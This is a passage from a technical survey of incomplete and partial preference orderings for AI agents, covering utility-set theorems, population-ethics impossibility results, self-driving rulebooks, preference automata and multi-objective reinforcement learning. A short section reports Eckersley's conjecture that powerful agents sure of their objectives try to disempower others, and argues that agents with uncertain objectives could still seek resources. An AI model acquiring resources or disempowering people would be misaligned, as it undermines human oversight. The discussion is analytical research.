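Most of the theory of choice under risk still holds without completeness. In 1962, Aumann kept transitivity, independence and a weak form of continuity, and showed that the expected value of a single utility can still complete a person's ranking of gambles, much as the sum of areas and samples does for the survey robot's routes. But nobody could tell from that utility which pairs of gambles the person had left unranked.

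### Agreement among many utilities

Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004) reproduced the gaps as well by using a set of utilities. Their theorem covers gambles over any finite set of outcomes, and many infinite ones. If a preorder on gambles satisfies independence and continuity, there is a set $\mathcal{U}$ of utilities such that

$$P \succsim Q \iff \mathbb{E}_P[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_Q[u] \ \text{ for every } u \in \mathcal{U}.$$

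One can picture the partial order as a committee in which every member has a veto. Continuity here requires only that rankings hold in the limit. If each gamble in one sequence is at least as good as its partner in another, and both sequences converge, then the first limit is at least as good as the second. This does not require a break-even gamble, which the survey robot's rule lacks.

For finitely many outcomes the proof is geometric. By independence, whether $P$ is at least as good as $Q$ depends only on the direction of the difference $P-Q$, meaning which outcomes gain probability, which lose it, and in what proportions. The directions that count as "no worse" form a closed convex cone, because transitivity ensures that adding two of them gives another and continuity ensures that the boundary is included. Any such cone can be described as the set of directions that lie on or to one side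 of each plane in some collection of planes through the origin. Each plane corresponds to one utility. If the preorder is complete, a single plane is enough, which is the ordinary von Neumann–Morgenstern case.

For the survey robot, the utilities are the number of areas and the number of samples. Route C, with a score of (2, 2), is undominated when the robot can only choose a route outright. If the robot can also choose a gamble, an even toss between A, with (4, 1), and B, with (1, 4), dominates C because it gives 2.5 areas and 2.5 samples on average.

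A relation of this form guides the agent where the utilities agree and leaves a gap where any two disagree. Once it has a gap, no single scalar objective is exactly equivalent to it. The relation also passes the openness test, provided no available gamble is best on every utility. But the theorem doesn't show how to find the utilities or why a designer should want more than one.

### From impossible rankings to partial ones

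Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) offers such a reason from population ethics, the part of philosophy that compares populations of different sizes and levels of wellbeing. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that no complete ranking of populations can meet all of a small set of conditions, each of which looks hard to reject. Four populations are enough to show how the simplest theorem works.

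- $w_1$ is a population in which everyone is equally and very happy.
- $w_2$ contains the same people, slightly happier, and a huge number of others whose lives are barely worth living.
- $w_3$ has as many people as $w_2$, all equally well off, at a level just above that of the people added in $w_2$.
- $w_4$ has as many people as $w_3$, all slightly better off, but with lives still barely worth living.

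Adding worthwhile lives while making everyone else happier shouldn't make a population worse, so $w_2$ is at least as good as $w_1$. If the added group is large enough, equality should outweigh the loss to the happy few, so $w_3$ is at least as good as $w_2$. Everyone is better off in $w_4$ than in $w_3$, so $w_4$ is better. Some very happy population should be at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living. If $w_1$ is that population, it is at least as good as $w_4$. These judgements form a cycle, much as the three engineers' votes did.

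Eckersley proposes leaving some of the linked pairs in the cycle unranked, and proves that every cycle of this kind needs at least two such pairs. Suppose a designer declines to rank $w_1$ against $w_2$ but keeps the other judgements. Then $w_1$ is at least as good as $w_4$, which is better than $w_3$, which is at least as good as $w_2$. Transitivity makes $w_1$ better than $w_2$, which the first condition was meant to prevent. Leaving $w_1$ and $w_4$ unranked as well removes the contradiction here. As an alternative, Eckersley considers keeping complete rankings but assigning probabilities to them. At least one condition in a cycle of $n$ steps then has a probability of at least $1/n$ of being violated, or at least a quarter in this example.

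The partial order avoids contradicting the four conditions by leaving gaps in the disputed places, but it doesn't satisfy them. A critic can instead reject one of the conditions, and some philosophers accept that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a small happy one. Eckersley replies that, with so little agreement about which conclusion to accept, it would be irresponsible to build one into a system now. That is a good reason only for what Sen calls a tentative gap. Eckersley also describes people as torn between objectives that fundamentally cannot be traded off, which would make the gap assertive. The theorems don't establish that the objectives can't be traded off, because confused intuitions about a complete ranking could produce the same cycle.

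Eckersley ends with two unproven conjectures. The first is that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others. The second is that agents with uncertain objectives will not, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. The committee picture suggests one way the second could fail. If every utility in the set is higher when the agent controls more resources, the committee members will all favor acquiring them, no matter how much they disagree about how to use them.

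### Rulebooks

To use a partial order, someone has to write it down. Engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, devised a format for doing so, which Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, call a rulebook. A rule $r$ gives each trajectory $x$ a number $r(x)\ge 0$ for how badly $x$ violates it, with 0 for full compliance. A speed rule might count the seconds spent over the limit, and a collision rule the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a preorder of priority on them. It ranks trajectories as follows:

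$$x \succsim y \iff \text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x)>r(y) \text{ there is an } r' \text{ above } r \text{ with } r'(x)<r'(y).$$

So for every rule on which $x$ does worse than $y$, it has to do better on a more important one. Censi and colleagues prove that this relation is always a preorder, and that two trajectories tie only if they violate every rule to the same degree.

In one of their examples, a car meets an obstacle in its lane. It can stop, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane line to leave more room.

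| Trajectory | Blocked by obstacle | Crosses lane line | Too close to obstacle | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| Close pass | 0 | 0 | 1 | longer |
| Wide pass | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

The rule against getting blocked has the highest priority. The lane and clearance rules come next, and neither has priority over the other. Path length comes last.

The close pass is better than stopping because it does worse only on length and does better on the blockage rule, which outranks length. The wide pass is also better than stopping, because the blockage rule outranks the lane rule too. The two passes are incomparable because the close pass does worse on clearance, the wide pass does worse on lane keeping, and the only rule above either of these treats both passes alike. The shorter path of the close pass makes no difference, because a low-priority rule cannot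 compensate for a loss on a higher one. As in the small-improvement argument, a fourth trajectory that also crosses the line but takes a longer path is worse than the wide pass and still incomparable with the close one.

A designer can make the close pass best by giving the lane rule priority over clearance, or make the wide pass best by doing the reverse. Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of edit never overturn a strict ranking between trajectories: adding a priority between rules, merging equally ranked rules into one score such as a weighted sum, and adding a new rule below all the others. A regulator could therefore publish a short national rulebook, and each manufacturer could add to it without contradicting it.

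The example passes the test of guidance because it excludes stopping when the car can pass. It cannot be reduced exactly to a scalar because of the incomparable pair. Openness depends on the rules. A trajectory with no violations is at least as good as every other, so a rulebook that the car can fully obey has an endpoint. A designer can avoid this by including a rule that no trajectory fully satisfies. For example, a rule for a robot that maps $n$ areas could define the violation as $1/(1+n)$, which falls as $n$ grows but never reaches zero.

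nuTonomy's cars did not plan with the gaps still in place. Developers first resolved them until the rules had a total order, and the planner then searched for the trajectory that came first lexicographically. The published experiments also use total orders. In one, two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, too close for it to stop. If all collisions count alike, the planner swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more distance to brake. If collisions for which the car is at fault have priority over the rest, it stays in its lane. The experiments demonstrate that a change of priority changes the driving, but they don't test how a planner copes with incomparable trajectories. At the time nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

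### Rules under uncertainty

The original rulebooks compare trajectories after the event, when everyone can see what the pedestrians and the other cars did. In March 2026, Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, adapted them for planning. Each rule gets a risk measure $\rho_r$, such as the expected or the worst-case violation, and a tolerance $\gamma_r$. A planned trajectory $\tau$ then has the score

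$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau)=\max\{\rho_r(\tau)-\gamma_r,\,0\},$$

and the rulebook compares these scores in the usual way. The result is still a preorder, whichever risk measures the designer picks.

The choice of measure matters a lot, though. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches pedestrians on a pavement. Slowing down makes a collision less harmful but more likely, because a pedestrian may take it as an invitation to cross. The collision rule measures harm by the square of the speed at impact.

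| Planned trajectory | Chance of collision | Expected violation | Worst-case violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.001 | 0.225 | 225 |
| Slow gently | 0.01 | 1.75 | 175 |
| Brake hard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move over by 1 metre | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lane keeping comes second in priority, followed by traffic flow and passenger comfort, which are unranked against each other. If the designer tolerates a one-in-a-thousand chance of collision, keeping speed violates no rule and is best. If the designer uses the worst case with a tolerance of 200, keeping speed exceeds that tolerance and gentle slowing is best, since it stays in the lane and disturbs traffic and passengers less than hard braking. With a tolerance of zero on every rule, hard braking is best. The priorities are the same in all three cases, so most of the guidance in this example comes from the risk settings.

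Either of these settings can violate independence, because a worst-case measure ignores probabilities and a tolerance acts like the limit on an expected total that Bowling and colleagues discuss. When independence fails, the theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok no longer applies. Tolerances can also reduce how much the ordering leaves undecided. Wongpiromsarn calls a trajectory safe if it is within tolerance on every rule, and proves that whenever a safe trajectory exists, the undominated trajectories are exactly the safe ones. These all tie, so any of them is acceptable under the rulebook.

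A follow-up, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, September 2026), compares policies instead of single trajectories. Its algorithm first refines the rulebook into a total order. It then keeps the policies with the least excess risk on the top rule, narrows those to the ones with the least excess risk on the next rule, and so on. To search, it divides the space of policies into boxes and discards those that cannot contain the best policy. If it has to stop early, it reports a bound on how far its answer may be from the best. Wongpiromsarn tested it on an artificial problem with a known answer and on a simulation of merging onto a motorway.

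A policy that is best under the refined order is undominated under the original one, so the paper treats the refinement as losing no generality. But like any completion, the refinement settles comparisons that the designer may have left open on purpose.

### Preference automata

A rulebook needs a score for each rule, but some purposes are easier to state as a list of things that might happen. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2022), in *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals*, imagine a gardener, Bob, with a robot bee that pollinates flowers until its battery runs out. Tulips have the shortest life, so Bob distinguishes four outcomes:

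- $p_1$: the bee pollinates tulips first and then at least one other kind;
- $p_2$: it pollinates two kinds, starting with daisies or orchids;
- $p_3$: it pollinates only tulips;
- $p_4$: it pollinates only daisies, only orchids, or nothing.

Bob ranks $p_1$ above everything else and $p_4$ below everything else, and leaves $p_2$ and $p_3$ unranked.

Such an ordering can be encoded in a preference automaton, a machine that takes in the events of a run one at a time and moves between a finite number of states. The states record just enough of the past to determine the outcome, so the designer's ordering becomes an ordering on groups of states. In *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024) build the automaton automatically from goals written in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "eventually" and "until".

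The longer paper also lets one run satisfy several goals, but its definition can then oddly rank a run that satisfies one goal strictly above a run that satisfies that goal and another. The definition compares two runs by the most preferred goals that each satisfies. Run $v$ is at least as good as run $w$ if every such goal of $v$ is at least as good as some such goal of $w$. Suppose a tourist has two incomparable goals, visiting a museum and visiting a park. A day with only the museum is at least as good as a day with both, since both days include the museum. The reverse fails because the park is not at least as good as the museum, so the museum-only day is strictly better. A designer can prevent this by listing "both" as a separate goal and ranking it above the other two. The problem doesn't arise in Bob's garden because his outcomes exclude one another.

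Rain and a wandering bird make the bee's results uncertain, so Bob needs to compare probability distributions over outcomes. Rahmani and colleagues do this with stochastic orderings from the mathematics of partially ordered sets. In the weak ordering, $P$ is at least as good as $Q$ if, for every outcome $x$, $P$ gives at least as much probability as $Q$ to the set of outcomes at least as good as $x$. The strong ordering makes the same comparison for every increasing set, meaning one that contains every outcome at least as good as at least one of its members. In both orderings, $P$ is strictly better if it also gives a higher probability than $Q$ to at least one of the sets compared.

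Suppose outcomes $a$ and $b$ are both better than $c$ and incomparable with each other. The relevant sets are $\{a\}$, $\{b\}$ and, for the strong ordering only, $\{a,b\}$. (The set of all outcomes always has probability 1.)

| Distribution over $(a,b,c)$ | $\{a\}$ | $\{b\}$ | $\{a,b\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P=(0.5,\,0.2,\,0.3)$ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| $Q=(0.4,\,0.2,\,0.4)$ | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| $R=(0.2,\,0.6,\,0.2)$ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

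$P$ is better than $Q$ because it moves probability from $c$ to $a$ without changing the probability of $b$. $P$ and $R$ are incomparable, even though $R$ has the lowest chance of the bad outcome, because $P$ is better on $\{a\}$ and $R$ is better on $\{b\}$. The two orderings agree here because the probability of $\{a,b\}$ is the sum of the probabilities of $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$.

The weak and strong orderings can disagree when one outcome is best. Suppose $a$ is better than $b$ and $c$, which are incomparable, and $d$ is worse than all three. In an example from Rahmani and colleagues, one distribution over $(a, b, c, d)$ is $(0,\,0.5,\,0.3,\,0.2)$ and another is $(0.3,\,0.2,\,0,\,0.5)$. The weak ordering ranks the second higher because it has a higher chance of $a$ and the same chance of "$b$ or better" and of "$c$ or better". The strong ordering also compares the chance of avoiding $d$,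 which is 0.8 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so it leaves the pair unranked. A third ordering, called weak\*, compares, for each outcome $x$, the chance of getting an outcome that is neither $x$ nor worse than $x$. This includes the chance of avoiding $d$ but not the chance of $a$ on its own, so weak\* ranks the first distribution higher. A designer who has ranked the outcomes therefore still has to choose how to order distributions over them, and that choice can reverse which distribution ranks higher.

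The strong and weak stochastic orderings disagree because they use different sets of utilities. The probability of a set is the expected value of a utility that equals 1 inside the set and 0 outside it, so each ordering ranks one option at least as high as another when every such utility it uses gives that option at least as high an expected value. With finitely many outcomes, the strong ordering is equivalent to requiring this of every utility that respects the designer's ranking. The weak ordering uses fewer utilities, so it can rank a pair even when a reasonable utility, such as one that depends only on avoiding $d$, gives the opposite ranking. The strong ordering leaves some pairs unranked partly because it doesn't use amounts. For example, it doesn't rank the toss between routes A and B above route C, whereas comparing the average numbers of areas and samples does.

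Rahmani and colleagues find a policy by combining the model of the garden with the automaton, so that the robot's state also records its progress towards each outcome. For each set in the chosen ordering, they define a separate objective of maximising the probability of ending in that set. They prove that a Pareto-optimal policy, one undominated on these objectives, is also undominated in the stochastic ordering. In the abstract of the 2022 paper, they also claim the converse, which isn't stated in the theorem but follows from the same fact that each objective's value equals the probability of ending in its set.

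In the case study, the bee can fly for 12 steps. Rahmani and colleagues drew 100 random sets of weights, computed the policy with the highest weighted sum of objectives for each set, and found that none of the 100 policies dominated another. The policies differ widely. One ends in $p_1$ with probability 0.24 and in $p_3$ with probability 0.74, while another always ends in $p_2$.

The policies differ because their weights differ. Under the first policy's weights, $p_1$ is worth 1, $p_3$ is worth 0.33 and $p_2$ is worth 0.29, so the bee should try for $p_1$, and if it fails it usually ends in $p_3$. Under the other policy's weights, $p_2$ is worth 0.90, so taking it for certain is better than gambling on $p_1$. Small changes in the environment can also change where the bee ends up. With equal weights and reliable flight, it ends in $p_3$ 70 per cent of the time. If each move has only a 0.7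 probability of success, it ends in $p_2$ 82 per cent of the time.

Bob's ordering excludes dominated policies and has no exact scalar equivalent, although each policy in the case study maximises some scalar. It does less well on openness, because a policy that always produced $p_1$ would be at least as good as every other, and only the bird, the rain and the battery prevent such a policy. The ordering of $a$, $b$ and $c$ is more open because it has no single best outcome, but its designer still has to list in advance every accomplishment that counts.

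Test-driven reinforcement learning, presented at the AI conference AAAI, describes a task by tests on trajectories instead of a hand-written reward. Pass–fail tests define the task, and graded tests help the agent learn. The method compares trajectories lexicographically, fits a return function to the comparisons, and trains the policy to maximise it. This guides the agent, but passing every test is an endpoint, and the fitted return ranks every pair of trajectories. A designer could instead compare trajectories by the sets of tests they pass, which would leave a trajectory that passes only tests 1 and 2 unranked against one that passes only tests 1 and 3.

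### What an open-ended version would need

All these constructions suit runs that finish. Rahmani and colleagues assume that every policy eventually terminates, and a car's journey ends at its destination. An agent that explores indefinitely would have to compare partial histories. The obvious method, scoring each run as if it stopped now, can go badly wrong.

In Bob's garden, a bee that has done nothing and a bee that has pollinated one daisy are tied, because both would end in $p_4$ if they stopped. But only the first can still reach $p_1$. A better comparison would account for what each bee can still do. For instance, one partial history could count as at least as good as another if, for every policy available after the second, some policy available after the first does at least as well. This relation is a preorder, though computing it means solving a planning problem for each comparison.

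Rulebooks have a different difficulty. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues measure clearance by the closest approach during the whole trajectory. Suppose the threshold is 1 metre, clearance has priority over path length, and two cars have made the following trips.

1. The first car passed an obstacle at 0.8 metres and has travelled 100 metres. The second kept a full metre away and has travelled 110 metres. The violations are 0.2 and 0, so the second trip is better.
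2. Both cars now pass a van at 0.5 metres and travel another 50 metres. The closest approach is 0.5 metres in both trips, so the clearance rule ties them.
3. Path length decides, and the first trip is better, by 150 metres to 160.

Adding the same continuation to both trips has reversed their ranking. Summing the violations across obstacles prevents this, since the totals are then 0.7 and 0.5 and the second trip stays ahead. Wongpiromsarn notes that existing planning algorithms for rulebooks already require rules whose violations can be summed, which keeps the computation manageable. In an endless run, the totals may grow without limit, and the designer would need discounting, average rates or a comparison of running totals. Favoring low totals can also reward inactivity, since a parked car breaks no speed limits.

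Outcomes that nobody has imagined are harder still. Rahmani and colleagues add one more goal to cover all runs that satisfy none of the listed ones. All unforeseen outcomes then tie, even if one is a discovery and another is a disaster.

Treating each new outcome as incomparable with every other outcome avoids the false ties but gives the agent less guidance. For example, a new outcome $x$ might be incomparable with the earlier outcomes $a$, $b$ and $c$. A policy that leads to $c$ with probability 0.99 and to $x$ with probability 0.01 is then not dominated by a policy that always leads to $a$, because only the first has any chance of $x$. An agent could justify almost any behaviour by pointing to a small chance of a new outcome.

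Rulebooks handle new situations better because they score features of a trajectory and don't need a list of outcomes. Existing rules can score a new kind of manoeuvre, since it still has a speed, a clearance and a length. But a new kind of harm violates no existing rule, so it counts as full compliance until someone writes a rule against it. Adding that rule is guaranteed to preserve every earlier ranking only if it goes at the bottom, and a rule against a serious harm may belong at the top. An open-ended rulebook would therefore need a way to overturn some of its earlier rankings, which the three permitted edits don't allow.

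## Vector rewards and trade-offs

The survey robot's rule needs two totals for each trip, the number of areas mapped and the number of samples identified. The robot can keep both totals as it goes if the reward at each step is a list of numbers, one for each criterion. Researchers call this list a vector reward, and learning from it multi-objective reinforcement learning. A vector reward doesn't rank policies on its own, so the designer has to add a rule for comparing the totals. Most of the rules in use rank every pair of policies, so keeping the criteria separate doesn't guarantee that any policies stay incomparable.

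### The Pareto front and weighted sums

With $d$ criteria, the reward at step $t$ is a vector $\mathbf{r}_t$ of $d$ numbers, and the value of a policy $\pi$ is the vector of its expected discounted totals:

$$\mathbf{V}^\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbf{r}_t\Big].$$

*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) applies Pareto dominance, the survey robot's rule, to these values. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. If the robot must choose a single route from A (4, 1), B (1, 4), C (2, 2) and D (1, 1), and cannot mix them, the front consists of A, B and C.

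The most common way to pick one policy from the front is to use a weighted sum. If areas have a weight of $w$ and samples have a weight of $1-w$, route A scores $1+3w$, route B scores $4-3w$, and route C scores 2 for any $w$. The better of A and B always scores at least 2.5, so no weighted sum picks C, even though no other route on the list dominates it. On a graph of areas against samples, C lies below the straight line from A to B.

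Choosing between A and B by a fair coin toss gives an average of (2.5, 2.5), which dominates C, but every actual trip still yields four of one thing and one of the other. A designer who wants balance might use the smaller of the two counts as the score, but the result depends on whether she averages the counts before or after taking the smaller one.

| Score | A | B | C | Even toss of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
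| Weighted sum with equal weights | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Smaller of the two average counts | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Average of each trip's smaller count | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The second row suits someone with a fleet of robots, because the results of their trips add up. The third row, which ranks C first, suits someone who will survey the site once.

Weighted sums miss part of the front when policies can't randomise. When they can, the set of achievable values is convex, according to a proof by Lu and others that Chen and colleagues cite. Every point on the front then has the highest weighted sum for some choice of weights, but some points only tie for it. At equal weights, the toss ties with A and B, as the first row shows, so the agent has no reason to toss.

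### How much of the front do learners find?

In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) tested three learning methods on Deep Sea Treasure, a small game in which a submarine looks for treasure. The submarine loses one point per step, and the more valuable treasures are farther away. The version they used has ten undominated solutions, and its whole front curves inwards like the dent at C.

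The first method learns to maximise a weighted sum. The second uses Chebyshev scalarisation. It sets an ideal point slightly better than the best result on each criterion, then minimises the largest weighted shortfall from that point. With an ideal point of (4, 4) and equal weights, route C falls short by 2 on each criterion, while A and B each fall short by 3 on one of them, so C is the best route by this measure. Shah and Jeewa trained both methods separately for each of 11 weight settings. The third method, Pareto Q-learning, learns many undominated solutions in a single run. The results are averages over ten trials.

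| Method | Solutions found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| True front | 10 | 801.84 |

Hypervolume is the size of the region that a set of solutions dominates, measured from a poor reference point. With (0, 0) as the reference point, the survey robot's routes A and B together dominate an area of 7, and C adds 1. In the experiment, two of the ten solutions were enough to reach 97 per cent of the hypervolume, so reporting only hypervolume would have hidden most of the difference between the methods.

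Whether the missing solutions matter again depends on whether someone cares about the average over many dives or the result of a single one. The weighted sum found the two extremes, with discounted totals for treasure and steps of (1, −1) and (18.61, −8.64). One of the solutions it missed is (6.78, −7.46). A submarine that chose the far treasure at random about a third of the time, and the near one otherwise, would average the same 6.78 in treasure with a step total of only about −3.5. Someone who cares only about averages therefore loses nothing by having just the two extremes, but someone who needs a middling treasure from a single dive does.

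In a second game, Four-Room, the agent collects three kinds of shape, and the weighted sum did better than Chebyshev. Shah and Jeewa report 14 and 11 solutions in their text but 12 and 9 in their table. They could not run Pareto Q-learning on this game because it stores values for every state-action pair, and the game has too many. Their evidence for learning the whole front at once therefore comes only from the smaller game.

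The first two methods train on a single number for each weight setting. Pareto Q-learning keeps the criteria separate, but one measure it can use to choose actions, hypervolume, is also a single number. Hypervolume affects which actions the learner tries but does not determine which of the finished policies someone should use.

### Lexicographic and thresholded orders

Weights are hard to set when the criteria are things like money, time and carbon emissions. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) starts from an order of importance instead. In a plain lexicographic order, the survey robot's designer would compare areas first and use samples only to break ties.

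When scores are whole numbers and outcomes are certain, a large enough weight gives the same ranking. If no trip identifies more than four samples, the score $5x+y$, for $x$ areas and $y$ samples, works because an extra area adds 5 and samples add at most 4.

The score can disagree with the lexicographic order when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one policy never takes samples and maps two areas nine times in ten and three areas otherwise, for an average of (2.1, 0). Another always maps two areas and identifies four samples, for an average of (2.0, 4). The lexicographic order, applied to averages, ranks the first policy higher. The score, which gives 5 points per area and 1 per sample, ranks the second higher, by 14 to 10.5. Raising the weight on areas to some larger $W$ doesn't remove the problem, because four extra samples still outweigh any average advantage smaller than $4/W$ of an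 area.

If both scores can be any real number, no single numerical score can reproduce the lexicographic order. Suppose a function $u$ did. For each value of $x$, $u(x,1)$ would be higher than $u(x,0)$, leaving an interval between them, and the intervals for different values of $x$ could not overlap. Each interval would contain a different fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as real numbers, but there are fewer. An order can therefore be irreducible without leaving any options incomparable. But a lexicographic order fails the openness test because it ranks every pair.

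A strict order of importance also makes the second criterion nearly irrelevant, since averages rarely tie exactly. The thresholded version addresses this by setting a threshold for every criterion except the last and ignoring gains above it. With a threshold of two areas, the robot's routes A, B, C and D become (2, 1), (1, 4), (2, 2) and (1, 1), and the ranking is C, A, B, D. Route C now comes first, although no weighted sum picks it. However, the designer's own ranking of A+ (5, 1) and A is lost, because the two now tie.

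The usual learning method, Q-learning, relies on the Bellman equation, in which the best total reward from a state equals the next reward plus the best total from the state that follows. This doesn't hold for thresholded orders, because the best action can also depend on rewards already collected. For example, a robot that has already mapped two areas should take samples, while one in the same place that has mapped none should map. Tercan and Prabhu show that lexicographic versions of Q-learning can fail on ordinary tasks where reaching a goal comes first and the quality of the path second. Their alternative adjusts the policy directly. Each update improves the most important criterion still below its threshold, moving only in directions that should protect the criteria above it. The method uses no weighted sum in training or selection, but the designer must still rank all the criteria in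 advance.

### What a vector can express

In Abel and colleagues' work on Markov rewards, a designer named Alice accepts only the two policies that take different actions in two states. No Markov reward makes exactly those two policies optimal. Abel and colleagues attribute their negative results to the Markov restriction, so one remedy is a reward that depends on history. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) offers another remedy, a vector reward with a minimum total for each component.

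In the example, action 1 earns (0, 0) and action 2 earns (1, −1). The discount factor is 0.9 and the minimums are 2 and −8. The second reward is the negative of the first, so the two minimums require the discounted count of action 2 to lie between 2 and 8. Always taking action 2 gives a count of 10 and never taking it gives 0, so both policies fail. If the agent changes state at every step, the two policies that Alice accepts give counts of about 5.3 and 4.7.

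In Miura's general result, each policy is a point given by how often, with discounting, it takes each action in each state. Each minimum is then a flat boundary through the space of these points. A vector reward with minimums can separate the accepted policies from the rejected ones exactly when no rejected point is an average of accepted points. This is always possible if all the policies are deterministic and no accepted policy shares a point with a rejected one, and it takes at most one criterion for each rejected policy. A single criterion is enough only if no average of accepted points equals an average of rejected points.

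The method can't exclude some randomised policies. If Alice's agent changes state at every step, a policy that tosses a fair coin at each step has a description exactly halfway between those of her two accepted policies, so she can't reject it while keeping both of them, however many criteria she adds.

A set of acceptable policies still sorts policies into only two levels, acceptable and unacceptable. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), by Skalse and Abate, treats a task as an ordering of all policies, which is more demanding. In the survey robot example, a vector can produce an ordering that no single reward can reproduce. Under the rule "maximise the smaller average count", A and B tie at 1, but tossing a coin to choose between them scores 2.5. Any single reward that ties A and B must also tie the coin toss with them, as independence requires.

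In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of stating an objective, including multi-objective rewards, temporal logic, and reward machines, which use a small automaton to record part of the past. They count one way as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ordering of policies that the other can. They find none that is both the most expressive and easy to optimise. For instance, reward machines, temporal logic and long-run average rewards can each express a task that the other two cannot.

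Their definition requires each objective to rank every pair of policies, and they argue that all 17 formalisms meet this requirement. The multi-objective formalisms do so because each includes a rule for comparing vectors. Pareto dominance alone would not meet it, and Miura leaves the Pareto approach to future work. These results therefore show that vectors can express rankings that a single Markov reward can't, but they cover only rankings that compare every pair of policies.

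### Weights supplied by the user

A designer may not know the user's weights while the agent is learning, so many methods train one network that takes the weights as an input. Chen and colleagues base their method on reward-free learning, in which an agent prepares for any reward it might later receive.

The method uses two networks. The first turns each state-action pair into a list of numbers. When a user supplies a reward function, the agent multiplies each pair's list by its reward and averages the results to get a short code $z$ for the task. The second network takes a state, an action and $z$, and returns another list. The agent multiplies this list by $z$ entry by entry and adds the products to estimate the action's value, then takes the action with the highest estimate. For a task with several criteria, the agent computes $z$ from the user's weighted sum of the criteria.

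The original reward-free method trained the agent on random codes and did badly on these tasks. Chen and colleagues instead compute codes from randomly weighted rewards on small batches of past experience, so the agent trains on tasks more like those it will face. They tested their method on simulated walking and running robots with up to five criteria, using 3 million training steps and five runs per task. Across 500 random sets of weights, it beat each rival method on more than half. Performance fell only slightly when they trained on just a few weight settings, one for each criterion alone plus one with equal weights.

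They also trained a hopping robot on two criteria and then added one or two more, such as jump height, without retraining. This could help a designer who keeps thinking of new criteria, provided they can write each one as a reward.

"Reward-free" refers to how the agent prepares. The agent uses one weighted sum to guide its practice and another to decide what to do for the user. One of the test measures is also the average weighted total, and an agent that could offer route C as well as A and B would score no higher on it.

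### Criteria learned from people

All these methods need someone to write a reward for each criterion first. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the rewards from several human teachers who disagree. Each teacher watches pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one, and the system fits a separate reward model to each teacher's choices. It then trains six policies on different weighted sums of the learned rewards, shifting the weights during training to spread the policies out. Each person affected can then choose the policy that suits them best.

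In most of the tests, the teachers were programs. For the running robot, for example, one favoured speed and the other a slow, energy-saving gait. The closest competing method, PbMORL, also trains six policies but pools all the feedback in one model. LEMUR's hypervolume was clearly larger on one of the four tasks, a hopping robot (3.67 million versus 2.27 million). On the other three, the gap was within one standard deviation. Two simpler baselines that merged the teachers' feedback or rewards into one signal made no progress, which Adikari and colleagues take as evidence against merging.

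The scoring favours LEMUR over the two merging baselines, though. Each method's score for a teacher is the best return that any of its policies achieves. LEMUR has six policies and each baseline has one, so one LEMUR policy can satisfy the first teacher and a different one the second, even if none is a good compromise. The comparison with PbMORL doesn't have this problem. The test with human teachers was small. The researchers themselves judged 200 pairs of clips per teacher, in under half an hour each, and compared the resulting gaits by eye.

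LEMUR's training uses a scalar twice, first when the system reduces a teacher's judgements to a single score and again when it adds the teachers' scores. A person can choose the final policy without using a formula. But each available policy was trained on some weighted sum, and the teachers had no way to say that two clips were incomparable.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, add that answer. They argue that earlier methods, LEMUR among them, effectively turn the task into single-objective problems. In their framework a person can label one trajectory better, worse, equivalent or incomparable. Their model predicts the label from the vector of differences $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ between the two trajectories' scores. With two criteria, it gives each label a number:

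- better: $(\delta_1+\delta_2)/2$;
- worse: $-(\delta_1+\delta_2)/2$;
- equivalent: a constant $\alpha$;
- incomparable: $\gamma\,|\delta_1-\delta_2|/\sqrt{2}+\beta$.

A label's probability is proportional to the exponential of its number. Here $\gamma$ is the person's sensitivity to conflict between the criteria, not a discount factor. With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the model predicts "incomparable" with a probability of 64 per cent for routes A and B, where the differences are 3 and −3. For A and D, the differences are 3 and 0, and the most likely label is "better", at 43 per cent.

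When $\gamma$ is raised to 1, the model still meets the conditions that Drago and colleagues set for a sensible model, but "incomparable" becomes the most likely label for A and D, at 53 per cent, even though A dominates D. The conditions apply only to differences that shrink to zero and differences that are large and equal in size, so they don't cover an option that is far better on one criterion and equal on the other.

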